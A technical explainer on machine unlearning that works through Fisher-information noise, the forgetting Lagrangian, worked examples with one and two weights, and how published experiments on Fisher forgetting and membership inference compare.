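# Machine unlearning by perturbing weights: Fisher-information noise, null-space projection and selective dampening

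## What unlearning must achieve, and what Fisher information measures

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training examples from a trained machine learning model. The model is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable values called weights. Training adjusts these weights so that the network's outputs fit the data. Some unlearning methods edit the weights directly by adding random noise to them, moving them in chosen directions, or shrinking some of them. In most of these methods, a quantity from statistics called Fisher information determines which weights change and by how much.

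The usual motive for unlearning is a deletion request. Article 17 of the UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation, headed *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, entitles people to have an organisation erase personal data about them "without undue delay". *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists several grounds, including that the person withdraws consent and no other lawful basis remains. The UK regulator's guidance, the ICO's *Right to erasure*, gives organisations one month to respond. A photograph is easy to delete from a database, but its effect on a network is harder to remove, because training adjusted many weights in response to that photograph and thousands of others without recording which photograph caused which change.

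The organisation could train a new network from scratch without the photograph. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) calls this the gold standard but says it is often too expensive or practically impossible. The forget set is the training examples whose influence must be removed. The retain set is all the other training examples, on which the model should keep working. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set only, and is the standard that cheaper methods are meant to match.

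### Why the target is not 100% error

A network can classify an image correctly without having trained on it, so misclassifying an image is not the same as having forgotten it. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) showed this in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*. They trained one classifier on the faces of ten celebrities and another on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each case the forget set was 100 images of a single class. The original networks made no errors on those images. Networks retrained without them misclassified 15.3% of the faces and 19.3% of the CIFAR-10 images. They still got more than four in five right because they had learned the class from its other images.

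Those error rates are slightly higher than the retrained networks' errors on test images, 10.3% and 14.6%, perhaps because the affected class had lost some of its examples. The match is closer when the forget set is random. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that a network retrained without a random 1% of Tiny-ImageNet, a larger image collection, correctly classified 58.5% of the missing images and 59.5% of the test images. The original network had scored 99.96% on the same forget set. Unlearning should therefore lower accuracy on the forgotten images to about the level for unseen images, many of which networks classify correctly.

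Golatkar and colleagues turn this into a formal condition. Training involves chance (random starting weights, random order of examples), so there is no single retrained model to hit, only a distribution of possible ones. Write w for the weights after training, S for the unlearning edit, and f for anything an attacker might compute from the edited weights. Forgetting is complete with respect to f when

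KL( P(f(S(w)) | all data) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | retain set) ) = 0.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and equals zero only when they coincide. S₀ is some second edit that does not use the forget set. If the condition holds, nobody can tell from f whether the network ever trained on the forgotten data. But replacing every weight with the same constant also satisfies the condition, and it destroys the network. The edited network must therefore also keep its accuracy on the retain set, and nearly all the difficulty is in meeting both requirements at once.

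Recent theory suggests that some unlearning methods cannot always reach the target. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* proves that a method that uses only the forget set cannot always succeed. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) considers two linear models trained on the same data in different orders. Gradient ascent on the forget set, which increases the loss there, makes the models diverge exponentially fast, so after enough steps they cannot both be close to the same retrained model.

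### Three kinds of forget set

The retrained model's error on the forget set depends heavily on how that set was chosen. In class forgetting, the forget set is every example of one class. This is the only case where 100% error is the right target, because a network retrained without any images of a class cannot learn its label. Golatkar and colleagues' retrained networks did reach 100% error.

In subclass forgetting, the forget set is part of a class. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, used CIFAR-20, which groups CIFAR-100's hundred classes into twenty broader ones. When they retrained a ResNet-18 (a common image network with about 11 million weights) without rockets, it assigned 10.7% of the rockets to the correct broader class, vehicles. When they retrained it without pictures of the sea, it still classified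 91.5% of those correctly, presumably because the sea looks like the other landscapes in its group and a rocket looks little like a car. So an unlearned model may need to misclassify most of one forgotten subclass but classify most of another correctly. Golatkar and colleagues' 100 images of one class also count as subclass forgetting under this definition, though the images have only their label in common.

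Random data forgetting draws the forget set at random from all classes. Foster and colleagues removed 100 random CIFAR-10 images. The original network classified 95.3% of them correctly and the retrained one 94.1%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. An unlearning method therefore has to remove an influence that barely changes accuracy on the forgotten images.

### How papers measure forgetting

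Most papers report accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and a test set that no model trained on. Accuracy on the forget set should match the retrained model's, and the other two should stay high. Some reporting habits can mislead. In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) report "unlearning accuracy", which is 100% minus accuracy on the forget set. Their model retrained without a random tenth of CIFAR-10 scores 5.4%, which means it classified 94.6% of the missing images correctly. They warn that higher is not necessarily better, and they average each method's distance from the retrained model over several measures. For class forgetting, they leave the forgotten class out of the test set. Golatkar and colleagues evidently keep it in, since test error on their face dataset rises from 10.2% to 18.4% when they retrain without one of the ten celebrities.

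A membership inference attack tries to tell from a model whether an example was in its training data. It relies on networks tending to be more confident on examples they trained on. Jia and colleagues, for instance, fit a small classifier to the network's confidence on retain-set and test images, then apply it to the forget set. Papers report the result in different ways. Foster and colleagues count the forgotten examples that the attack judges to be members of the training set, whereas Jia and colleagues count those it judges not to be. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* reports the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 50% is equivalent to guessing.

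| Experiment | What the number is | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues, rocket class of CIFAR-100 | share judged members | 93.4% | 1.0% |
| Foster and colleagues, 100 random CIFAR-10 images | share judged members | 75.8% | 74.2% |
| Jia and colleagues, one CIFAR-10 class | share judged non-members | – | 100% |
| Jia and colleagues, random tenth of CIFAR-10 | share judged non-members | – | 13.1% |
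| *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, random 1% of Tiny-ImageNet | AUC | 81.6% | 49.3% |

The two random CIFAR-10 rows are similar, although they look contradictory. If the attack judges 13.1% of the images to be non-members, it judges the other 86.9% to be members, even though the retrained network never saw any of them. These are false alarms on easy images, and because of them a score can be interpreted only alongside the retrained model's score. In Foster and colleagues' random row, the attack also gives almost the same figure for the original network as for the retrained one, so a method that changed nothing would look close to perfect. The Tiny-ImageNet experiment separates the two networks much better, because the original was far more accurate on its training images than on new ones. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) argues against using membership inference to audit unlearning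 at all, and *RULER* (2026) describes a method that passes tests on a network's outputs yet moves the forgotten records unusually far from the retained ones inside the network.

Relearn time is the amount of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that a network needs to recover what it was made to forget, and it can reveal knowledge that the outputs don't show. Golatkar and colleagues measure it by counting the passes through the forget set before the loss falls to a fixed threshold. If the network relearns almost at once, it probably still held most of the knowledge. They tried a simple baseline that trains the network to do badly on the forget set. When the forget set was a whole class of faces, the baseline matched the retrained model on every error rate but relearned the class very quickly. The remaining practical measure is run time. Retraining took Jia and colleagues about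 43 minutes, and a slower method makes sense only if the retain set is no longer available.

Unlearning too aggressively causes the Streisand effect, in which the forgotten data stand out because the model treats them unlike ordinary unseen data. In an example that Foster and colleagues repeat from earlier work, a network that recognises other aircraft but labels one Boeing a mushroom has evidently been tampered with. Golatkar and colleagues saw the effect when they trained a network on random labels for the forget set. Its predictions on those images clustered around pure guessing, unlike those of the original or retrained network. On the subclass of sea pictures, Foster and colleagues' attack classified 52% of the images as members when it examined the retrained network, but only 4% after a method that retrains on random wrong labels and 0% after one that copies an incompetent "teacher"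 network. The two lower scores do not show better privacy, because they are so far from the retrained network's.

### From the Hessian to Fisher information

To edit weights without wrecking the network, one has to know which weights the retained data depend on. Let L(w) be the loss, the quantity that training minimises, here the average of −log p(y | x, w), where p(y | x, w) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label y of input x. For a small change δ in the weights,

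L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here g is the gradient, the list of first derivatives of the loss, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives for every pair of weights. At the end of training g is close to zero, so the effect of a small weight change depends mainly on the Hessian term. Moving the weights in a direction of large curvature raises the loss much more than moving them the same distance in a flat one.

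The Hessian is far too big to use in full. It has 6.5 million entries for the 2,600-weight network in *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989), and more than 10¹⁴ for a ResNet-18. *Optimal Brain Damage* therefore keeps only the diagonal, estimates the increase in loss from deleting a weight wᵢ as ½ Hᵢᵢwᵢ², and prunes the weights with the smallest estimates. Elastic weight consolidation, introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), uses a closely related diagonal to hold important weights in place while a network learns a new task. Unlearning uses the same measure of importance to target the weights that matter to the forget set.

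Kirkpatrick and colleagues replaced the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix. For one input x and one possible label y, let s be the gradient of log p(y | x, w) with respect to the weights w. The Fisher information matrix F is the average of ssᵀ over the inputs, with the labels y drawn from the model's own predictions. Some papers sum instead of averaging, which only rescales F. F measures how sensitive the predictions are to each weight or pair of weights. If the weights move by a small δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½ δᵀFδ. Computing F requires only first derivatives, and unlike the Hessian, F never has negative curvature. The diagonal Fisher keeps only the average squared gradient for each weight and ignores interactions between weights.

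### A model with one weight

As an example of these quantities small enough to work out by hand, take a logistic model with a single weight w, which predicts label 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)) and label 0 otherwise. Suppose there are ten training examples, all with x = 1, nine with label 1 and one with label 0. The best fit is p = 0.9, which requires w = ln 9 ≈ 2.20.

The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to w is (y − p)x, which is 0.1 when the label is 1 and −0.9 when it is 0. The model itself predicts these labels with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so the Fisher information is

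F = 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09.

The second derivative of the loss is p(1 − p)x², which is also 0.09, whatever the example's label. Moving w by 0.5 in either direction should therefore raise the average loss by about ½ × 0.09 × 0.5² ≈ 0.011. The true increase is 0.010 when w goes up and 0.013 when it goes down, so the approximation is decent for a step nearly a quarter the size of the weight.

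The formula p(1 − p)x² also shows why a weight's Fisher information can differ between data sets. If x = 0 for an example, the weight has no effect on that example, so its Fisher information there is zero. A weight attached to a feature that appears only in the forget set therefore has zero Fisher information on the retain set and positive Fisher information on the forget set. The contrast is seldom this clear in a real network, but Fisher forgetting and selective synaptic dampening both rely on differences of this kind. Fisher forgetting adds more noise to weights with low Fisher information on the retain set. Selective synaptic dampening shrinks weights whose diagonal Fisher is much larger on the forget set than on the whole training set.

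### When Fisher and Hessian part

In the logistic model the Fisher information and the Hessian are equal at every value of w, but in a deep network they generally differ. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) explains why. For the usual losses, the Hessian is the sum of two terms. The first comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs and equals the Fisher information matrix. The second multiplies each example's residual, the gap between prediction and label, by the curvature of the outputs as a function of the weights.

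The second part vanishes if the outputs are linear in the weights, as in linear and logistic regression, or if the network fits every example perfectly. It also averages to zero when the model's predicted probabilities match the true ones, a case that *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) describes for a model approaching its ideal optimum. Otherwise the two matrices differ, and they can differ greatly early in training or on data that the network fits badly. Kirkpatrick and colleagues and Foster and colleagues both describe the Fisher information as equivalent to the second derivative of the loss, which is reasonable shorthand for a well-trained network but isn't true in general.

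A more common mistake is to use the empirical Fisher, which takes the training labels in place of labels drawn from the model's predictions. In the example above the two versions agree, because nine squared gradients of 0.01 and one of 0.81 again average 0.09. But suppose that all ten labels are 1. Training then keeps increasing w without limit, and by w = 5 the model predicts label 1 with probability 0.993. The Fisher information is now 0.0066 and the empirical Fisher 0.000045, about 150 times smaller. With squared-error loss, the empirical Fisher goes to zero as the fit becomes perfect, but the true Fisher does not. Kunstner and colleagues point out that large networks fit their training data almost perfectly, which is when the empirical Fisher fails. They also give logistic regression examples in which the classifier is quite accurate but the empirical Fisher is badly wrong even at the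 minimum, because the model's assumptions do not hold. The choice matters for unlearning because a method usually starts from a well-fitted network. There is little reason to use the empirical Fisher, since drawing a single label per example from the model's predictions gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation.

Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, found that popular software libraries take a further shortcut, adding up the gradients of a whole batch of examples and squaring the total instead of squaring each gradient first. Gradients of opposite sign then cancel. In the first ten-example model, nine gradients of 0.1 and one of −0.9 sum to zero, so a single batch of all ten would give the weight zero importance. Van de Ven compared the versions inside elastic weight consolidation on a sequence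 of CIFAR-10 tasks. The exact diagonal gave 84.9% accuracy, the empirical one 83.3% and the batched one 83.4%, against 69.5% without any protection. Standard errors were around 0.7 points, so the cruder estimates seem to lose little accuracy. On an easier benchmark, however, the batched version needed a penalty strength orders of magnitude larger than the exact one, so a setting tuned for one version of the Fisher cannot safely be used with another.

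The diagonal is itself a large simplification. Le Cun and colleagues could predict the damage from pruning until they had deleted about 30% of the weights, after which the neglected interactions and higher-order terms made the predictions inaccurate. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the approximation by adding noise to the weights of a network that had learned to play an Atari video game. Noise shaped by the inverse of the diagonal Fisher, larger where the Fisher was small, hurt the score less than the same amount of noise spread evenly, so the diagonal carries information about which weights matter. They then added noise only to the weights that had no effect on the output according to the Fisher. In theory this should not have changed the score, but it fell just as much as under the inverse-Fisher noise. They concluded that they had been overconfident about which weights were unimportant.

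## Adding noise shaped by Fisher information

Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise to a network to find out which of its weights mattered. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, by Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, proposed Fisher forgetting, which uses noise to hide the difference between a network trained on all the data and one trained without the forget set. If the two networks' weights differ only slightly, nobody can tell which is which once both receive enough random noise. Noise also damages a network, so the method puts most of it on weights that the retain set hardly depends on.

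### The forgetting Lagrangian

The condition for complete forgetting involves f, whatever an attacker computes from the edited weights, and nobody knows f in advance. Golatkar and colleagues get round this with a standard property of the KL divergence: processing two random quantities in the same way cannot make their distributions easier to tell apart. The divergence between the weights themselves is therefore an upper limit for every possible f:

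KL( P(f(S(w)) | all data) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | retain set) ) ≤ KL( P(S(w) | all data) ‖ P(S₀(w) | retain set) ).

The average of this divergence over possible forget sets also limits how much an attacker can learn about any attribute of the forgotten data. This limit applies only to information that the retain set does not already reveal. For example, no unlearning method could prevent someone from guessing that a deleted photograph of a face showed two eyes.

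Enough noise would drive the right-hand side to zero but ruin the network, so the method minimises a sum of two costs, the forgetting Lagrangian:

ℒ = E[ Lᵣ(S(w)) ] + λ KL( P(S(w) | all data) ‖ P(S₀(w) | retain set) ).

Here Lᵣ is the loss on the retain set, E is the average over the noise, and λ is a positive number that the user chooses. A larger λ increases forgetting and lowers the network's accuracy.

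### Comparing runs with the same seed

The second cost is hard to calculate, because P(S(w) | all data) covers every network that training could have produced. Golatkar and colleagues replace it with something simpler by fixing the random seed ε, the number that determines every chance event in training. For a given seed, training on all the data produces one set of weights w, and training on the retain set produces one set w′. The KL divergence between two mixtures of distributions is never larger than the average divergence between their matching components, so

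KL( P(S(w) | all data) ‖ P(S₀(w) | retain set) ) ≤ E_ε[ KL( P(S(w) | all data, ε) ‖ P(S₀(w) | retain set, ε) ) ].

This bound is useful only if w and w′ are close. The derivation therefore assumes that the forget set is small and that training is stable, meaning that a small change in the data leads to a small change in the final weights. Two runs of a large network can drift apart over many steps even from the same seed. To limit the drift, Golatkar and colleagues pretrained their networks on other data, then fine-tuned them on the data of interest. This made the bound much smaller but limited it to the fine-tuning data, so the forget set must not overlap with the pretraining set.

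Now let the edit be S(w) = h(w) + n, where h is a fixed shift of the weights and n is Gaussian noise with covariance Σ. Let S₀ add noise with the same covariance to the retrained weights, without any shift. For a fixed seed, both results are Gaussian and the divergence is

½ (h(w) − w′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(w) − w′).

This is half the squared distance between the shifted weights and the retrained ones, measured in units of the noise. One can reduce it by shifting the weights towards w′, adding noise along the remaining gap, or both. The retrained network used for comparison has also received noise, so even a perfect result would normally be a little less accurate than a network retrained without added noise.

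### The Newton step

The best shift is easy to find if the loss is quadratic. Let Hᵣ be the Hessian of the retain-set loss and w* the weights that minimise it. The gradient at w is then Hᵣ(w − w*), so

h(w) = w − Hᵣ⁻¹ ∇Lᵣ(w) = w*.

This is a Newton step, and if both training runs have converged, it gives exactly the retrained weights. It can be computed without the retain set if the Hessian of the full loss was stored after training. When losses are summed over examples, the retain set's Hessian is the stored Hessian minus the forget set's, and the retain set's gradient is the negative of the forget set's because the full gradient is zero at the minimum.

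When training stops early, the shift has to take account of the path. Under continuous gradient descent on a quadratic loss, one can work back from the final weights to the starting weights, then forward along the path that the retain set alone would have produced. Write H for the Hessian on all the data, d for H⁻¹∇L(w), dᵣ for Hᵣ⁻¹∇Lᵣ(w) and t for the training time. Then

h(w) = w − dᵣ + e^(−Hᵣt) e^(Ht) d + e^(−Hᵣt) (dᵣ − d).

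The main text of Golatkar and colleagues has d − dᵣ in the last bracket, but their proof gives dᵣ − d. Setting t = 0 confirms the proof's version, because w should stay unchanged when there is no training to undo, and only dᵣ − d leaves it unchanged.

They tested the full procedure on a small logistic regression in which one class consisted of two clusters of points, one of which was the forget set. To estimate the two distributions of weights, they trained 100 times with different seeds on each version of the data. After the shift and the noise, the distributions overlapped almost perfectly, and less than one nat (about 1.44 bits) of information about the forgotten cluster remained. The longer formula was necessary because training had stopped after ten passes through the data, before convergence.

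### How much noise in each direction

Real losses are not quadratic, so the shifted weights miss w′ by some error. Suppose this error is Gaussian with covariance Σₕ. Noise with covariance Σ raises the average retain loss by about ½ tr(HᵣΣ), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the average divergence is ½ tr(Σ⁻¹Σₕ). The forgetting Lagrangian becomes, apart from a constant,

½ tr(HᵣΣ) + ½ λ tr(Σ⁻¹Σₕ),

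and setting its derivative with respect to Σ to zero gives

Σ Hᵣ Σ = λ Σₕ.

If the error has the same variance σₕ² in every direction, the best noise has covariance Σ = √(λσₕ²) Hᵣ^(−1/2), which is proportional to the inverse square root of the retain-set Hessian Hᵣ.

For a single weight, noise of variance v raises the loss by ½Hᵣv and leaves a forgetting penalty of ½λσₕ²/v, which shrinks as v grows. The sum of the two is smallest at v = √(λσₕ²/Hᵣ). At this optimum, the standard deviation of the noise, √v, is proportional to Hᵣ^(−1/4). A weight with 10,000 times the curvature of another therefore gets noise one tenth as large.

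The assumption of equal error in every direction is doubtful, because retraining without a few examples probably moves the weights furthest in flat directions, where the remaining data constrain them only weakly. If the error's covariance is instead proportional to Hᵣ⁻¹, the same condition gives noise with covariance proportional to Hᵣ⁻¹. The noise's standard deviation is then proportional to Hᵣ^(−1/2), a much steeper dependence on curvature than under equal error.

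### What survives in a deep network

For deep networks, Golatkar and colleagues replace the Hessian with the diagonal Fisher of the retain set. They found the diagonal too crude for the Newton step but good enough for choosing the noise. They therefore dropped the shift altogether and kept only the noise. With n a vector of independent standard normal numbers, Fisher forgetting is

S(w) = w + (λσₕ²)^(1/4) F^(−1/4) n.

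The formula in the original paper omits the random vector n. Read literally, it would add a fixed amount to every weight, which would hide nothing. Becker and Liebig (2022), in *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty*, include n. They also merge λ and σₕ² into a single setting α, since the two occur only as a product and σₕ² is generally unknown.

The method computes the diagonal Fisher on the retain set, raises each weight's Fisher value to the power −1/4, multiplies it by the chosen scale and a fresh random number, and adds the result to the weight, with no further training. *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models* (2021) uses the name "Fisher" for a different algorithm, a Newton correction followed by noise. That algorithm is practical for linear models and comes with a guarantee under some conditions, but results for it provide little information about the noise-only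 version for deep networks.

Without the shift, the noise has to hide the whole gap between the original and retrained weights. Golatkar and colleagues measured the retain loss along the straight line joining the two networks and found it convex and almost flat, so noise along that line would barely raise the loss. But finding the line's direction requires retraining, and the diagonal Fisher adds noise to each weight separately. In a follow-up, *Forgetting Outside the Box*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020) concluded that the gap forces Fisher forgetting to add too much noise, which also erases what the network learned from the retain set. They therefore brought back a shift, calculated differently.

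The noise targets a whole class better than a small number of images, because the diagonal Fisher comes from the retain set alone. If the forget set is a whole class, the weights used only for that class receive heavy noise. The first paper illustrates this with two networks trained on handwritten digits from the same seed, one with 5s and one without. Some filters (the small pattern detectors in an image network) had specialised in 5s and differed between the two networks, while others were identical. But if the forget set is 100 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, leaving them out hardly changes the average squared gradients, so the noise is nearly the same whichever 100 images the network is supposed to forget.

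The exponent is less settled than the derivation suggests. An appendix to the first paper notes that F^(−1/2) worked better in the experiments than F^(−1/4). The follow-up uses noise with covariance λF⁻¹, which is the same F^(−1/2) scaling. This steeper dependence follows from assuming larger errors in flat directions.

### An example with two weights

Suppose a network has two weights, with Fisher information 10,000 and 1 on the retain set, and the noise has a scale factor of 0.1. Since 10,000^(−1/4) = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 on the first weight and 0.1 on the second. The expected rise in retain loss from each weight is half its Fisher information times the variance of its noise. The table gives the result for both exponents.

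| | Weight with F = 10,000 | Weight with F = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation with F^(−1/4) | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Expected rise in retain loss | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Standard deviation with F^(−1/2) | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Expected rise in retain loss | 0.005 | 0.005 |

With the derived exponent, the sensitive weight gets a tenth of the noise but still causes 99% of the damage. Spreading the same total variance evenly over the two weights would do far more damage, with an expected rise of about 25. With the steeper exponent, every weight causes equal damage.

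An expected rise of 0.005 is harmless for one weight, but the rises add up across weights because each weight's noise is independent and its contribution is never negative. A million weights with F = 1 and the same noise would give a predicted rise of 5,000. A network that guesses evenly among ten classes has a loss of only 2.3, so both the quadratic approximation and the network would have failed long before that point. Keeping the total rise to 0.1 in a network with 11 million weights would require a scale factor of about 0.00013 for F^(−1/2) noise, instead of 0.1.

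Both formulas also add enormous noise to weights with almost no Fisher information. This is a problem because a network can depend on weights that look irrelevant by this measure, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues' experiment had shown. Implementations clip the Fisher values to keep the noise finite, so the result depends on a threshold that is not part of the derivation.

### Variational forgetting

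The diagonal Fisher depends on gradients at a single point, which can mislead if the loss surface around it is irregular. Golatkar and colleagues therefore offer a second method, variational forgetting, which measures the retain loss under actual noise. It minimises

E[ Lᵣ(w + n) ] − λ log |Σ|

over the covariance Σ of the noise n. The determinant |Σ| is larger when the noise is larger, so the method adds as much noise as it can in all directions while keeping the retain loss low. In practice, one draws noise, computes the loss, and adjusts the noise levels by gradient descent. This takes repeated passes over retained data, although the weights themselves stay where they are until the end.

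For a quadratic loss, the solution is Σ = 2λHᵣ⁻¹. So near a well-behaved minimum, variational forgetting is equivalent to Fisher noise with the steeper exponent, which may be why the two methods gave similar results in most of the experiments.

### The original experiments

The main experiments used a small version of All-CNN, an image network built from convolutional layers. Golatkar and colleagues either pretrained it on the faces of 100 celebrities and fine-tuned it on those of ten others, or pretrained it on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. They used λ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ for both methods and repeated each experiment with three seeds. The forget set was either 100 images of one class or the whole class. The table gives average error rates in percent. The original networks made no errors on the forget and retain sets.

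| Forget set | Measure | Retrained | Fisher | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 faces | Forget error | 15.3 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| | Retain error | 0.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| | Test error | 10.3 | 14.5 | 13.7 |
| One celebrity | Forget error | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Retain error | 0.0 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| | Test error | 18.4 | 21.0 | 20.9 |
| 100 CIFAR-10 images | Forget error | 19.3 | 23.3 | 6.3 |
| | Retain error | 0.0 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
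| | Test error | 14.6 | 19.8 | 20.9 |
| One CIFAR-10 class | Forget error | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Retain error | 0.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| | Test error | 21.1 | 23.7 | 22.8 |

Both methods made the network forget whole classes completely, and test accuracy fell by about two or three points. Forgetting only 100 images did more damage and worked less well. This fits the explanation above, since a class has its own weights, unlike an arbitrary selection of its images. With Fisher noise, the network's error on the 100 CIFAR-10 images was close to the retrained network's, but on the faces it was only about half as high.

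After the variational edit for the 100 CIFAR-10 images, the network misclassified 6.3% of the images it was meant to forget and 8.8% of those it was meant to keep. In repeat experiments on a reduced ResNet-18, the corresponding figures for faces were 3.0% and 11.7%. In both cases, the errors on the forget set look like part of the general damage to the network rather than forgetting. Fisher noise did better on the same ResNet, with 17.7% and 10.4%, but the retrained network misclassified 29.0% of the forgotten faces. Results also varied widely between seeds, with a retain error of 8.0 ± 4.3% for Fisher noise on the 100 CIFAR-10 images.

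Measured by error rates alone, adding noise was worse at forgetting a class than the simple baseline of training the network to do badly on that class. The evidence for noise comes from other measures. Networks with added noise took longer to relearn the forgotten images than networks edited by simpler methods, which put their relearn times closer to the retrained network's. Their confidence on the forgotten images was also closer to the retrained network's than to the original's.

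This is evidence that noise removes knowledge that the simpler methods only suppress. But relearn time does not distinguish forgetting from general damage, because a network with noise added throughout its weights may need more training to relearn anything, whether or not the noise destroyed information specific to the forget set.

### What the information bound can rule out

Unlike the simpler methods, adding noise also lets one calculate an upper limit on the information left in the weights. To do this, Golatkar and colleagues trained an original and a retrained network from the same seed, worked out the noise for each, and computed the KL divergence between the two resulting Gaussian distributions. The derivation calls for an average over many seeds, but they used only one. The calculation requires a retrained network, so an organisation that wants to avoid retraining cannot use it to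 check its own deletions.

The table compares the bounds for Fisher noise on All-CNN with the maximum information that membership alone could provide. An image is either in the training set or not, so its membership carries at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, and the membership of 100 images carries at most about 69 nats.

| Forget set | Information bound (nats) | Most that membership can carry (nats) | Ratio |
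|---|---|---|---|
| 100 faces | 3,300 | 69 | 48 |
| 100 CIFAR-10 images | 33,400 | 69 | 482 |
| One CIFAR-10 class (5,000 images) | 458,100 | 3,466 | 132 |

Even the smallest bound is 48 times too large to rule out that an attacker could identify every one of the 100 faces as a training image, and membership in the training set is often the sensitive fact in a deletion request. The bound does rule out some larger leaks. It is 3,300 nats, or about 4,800 bits, while a single uncompressed colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is 24,576 bits, so the weights cannot contain an exact copy of all the forgotten pictures.

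If the two noise covariances are equal, a divergence of 3,300 nats means that the original and retrained weights lie about 81 standard deviations of the noise apart. Someone who knew both sets of weights could tell at once which set the noise had been added to. Real attackers seldom know this much, and a loose upper bound does not prove that the information is still there. Golatkar and colleagues point out that the bound covers an attacker who knows the whole training procedure and could simulate every possible run.

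More noise would tighten the bound but raise the loss on the retained data. The distance term is inversely proportional to the variance of the noise, while the expected rise in retain loss is proportional to it. Reducing the bound for the 100 faces from 3,300 nats to 69 would take about 48 times the variance and so, by the same approximation, raise the loss by 48 times as much. That network already misclassified 4.8% of the retained images, all of which the original network had classified correctly. For a fixed λ, the bound also rises with the size of the forget set, as it did when the set grew from a single image to a class of 404.

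### Why later results disagree

Foster and colleagues ran Fisher forgetting on a full-sized ResNet-18 and got far worse results. The table shows percent accuracy and the share of forgotten images that their attack classified as training data.

| Forget set | Network | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Judged members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vehicle class of CIFAR-20 | Retrained | 82.1 | 0.0 | 13.5 |
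| | Fisher | 5.8 | 0.0 | 47.1 |
| Rocket class of CIFAR-100 | Retrained | 72.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| | Fisher | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rocket subclass of CIFAR-20 | Retrained | 81.5 | 10.7 | 3.9 |
| | Fisher | 5.2 | 0.8 | 43.4 |

Guessing gives 5% accuracy with twenty classes and 1% with a hundred, so the noise had left these networks little better than guessing. Their zero accuracy on the forgotten classes matches the retrained model's, but this is not evidence of successful unlearning. The membership scores are just as hard to interpret, because the attack relies on confidence, which carries little information when a network's outputs no longer depend sensibly on the image. Foster and colleagues add that Tarun and colleagues had earlier reported a similar loss of accuracy on the retain set.

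Becker and Liebig found the opposite failure. They trained small fully connected networks on 1,000 handwritten digits, 100 from each class, with 20 different initialisations, and tried to make them forget between 1% and 100% of the 3s. After Fisher forgetting, the networks still classified every retained and forgotten digit correctly, and test accuracy stayed at 87%. Networks retrained without any 3s got none of the 3s right. On a similarly reduced CIFAR-10, Fisher forgetting again left accuracy practically unchanged. The result was the same for every value of α they tried. They blame the clipping of the Fisher values, which evidently left the noise too weak to change a prediction.

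When Jia and colleagues made a ResNet-18 forget one CIFAR-10 class at a time, Fisher forgetting was among the methods whose accuracy on the retained and test data came closest to that of a retrained model. They warn that the method needs careful tuning for each combination of data set and model.

The amount of noise is the most likely explanation for these differences. With covariance λF⁻¹, the predicted rise in retain loss is ½λ times the number of weights. At λ = 5 × 10⁻⁷, the rise is 0.25 for a network with a million weights and 2.75 for an 11-million-weight ResNet-18. The second figure is close to 3.0, the loss of a network that guesses among twenty classes. A setting that works on a small network can therefore ruin a larger one. Golatkar and colleagues' ResNet had half the usual number of filters and lacked the final block, so it was much smaller than the one Foster and colleagues used.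 If the standard deviation follows the derived formula, it grows only as the fourth root of λ, so the same value of λ has a quite different effect than it does with covariance λF⁻¹.

Pretraining probably contributed as well. Fine-tuning from shared weights keeps the original and retrained networks close together, and the method depends on this because it does not shift the weights to close the gap. Foster and colleagues also describe using 50 trial runs to choose the settings of their own method, but they describe no comparable search for Fisher noise. Their results show that Fisher noise can fail catastrophically, but not how well it would do on the same networks with a suitable noise scale.

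However, pretraining and careful tuning do not remove the trade-off between forgetting and accuracy. In the follow-up, Golatkar and colleagues tested Fisher noise on pretrained networks and very small data sets, where the task was to forget 25 images of one class out of 500. Fisher noise matched the forgetting of their new method only by causing high error on the retain and test sets, and in some cases its membership scores suggested a Streisand effect.

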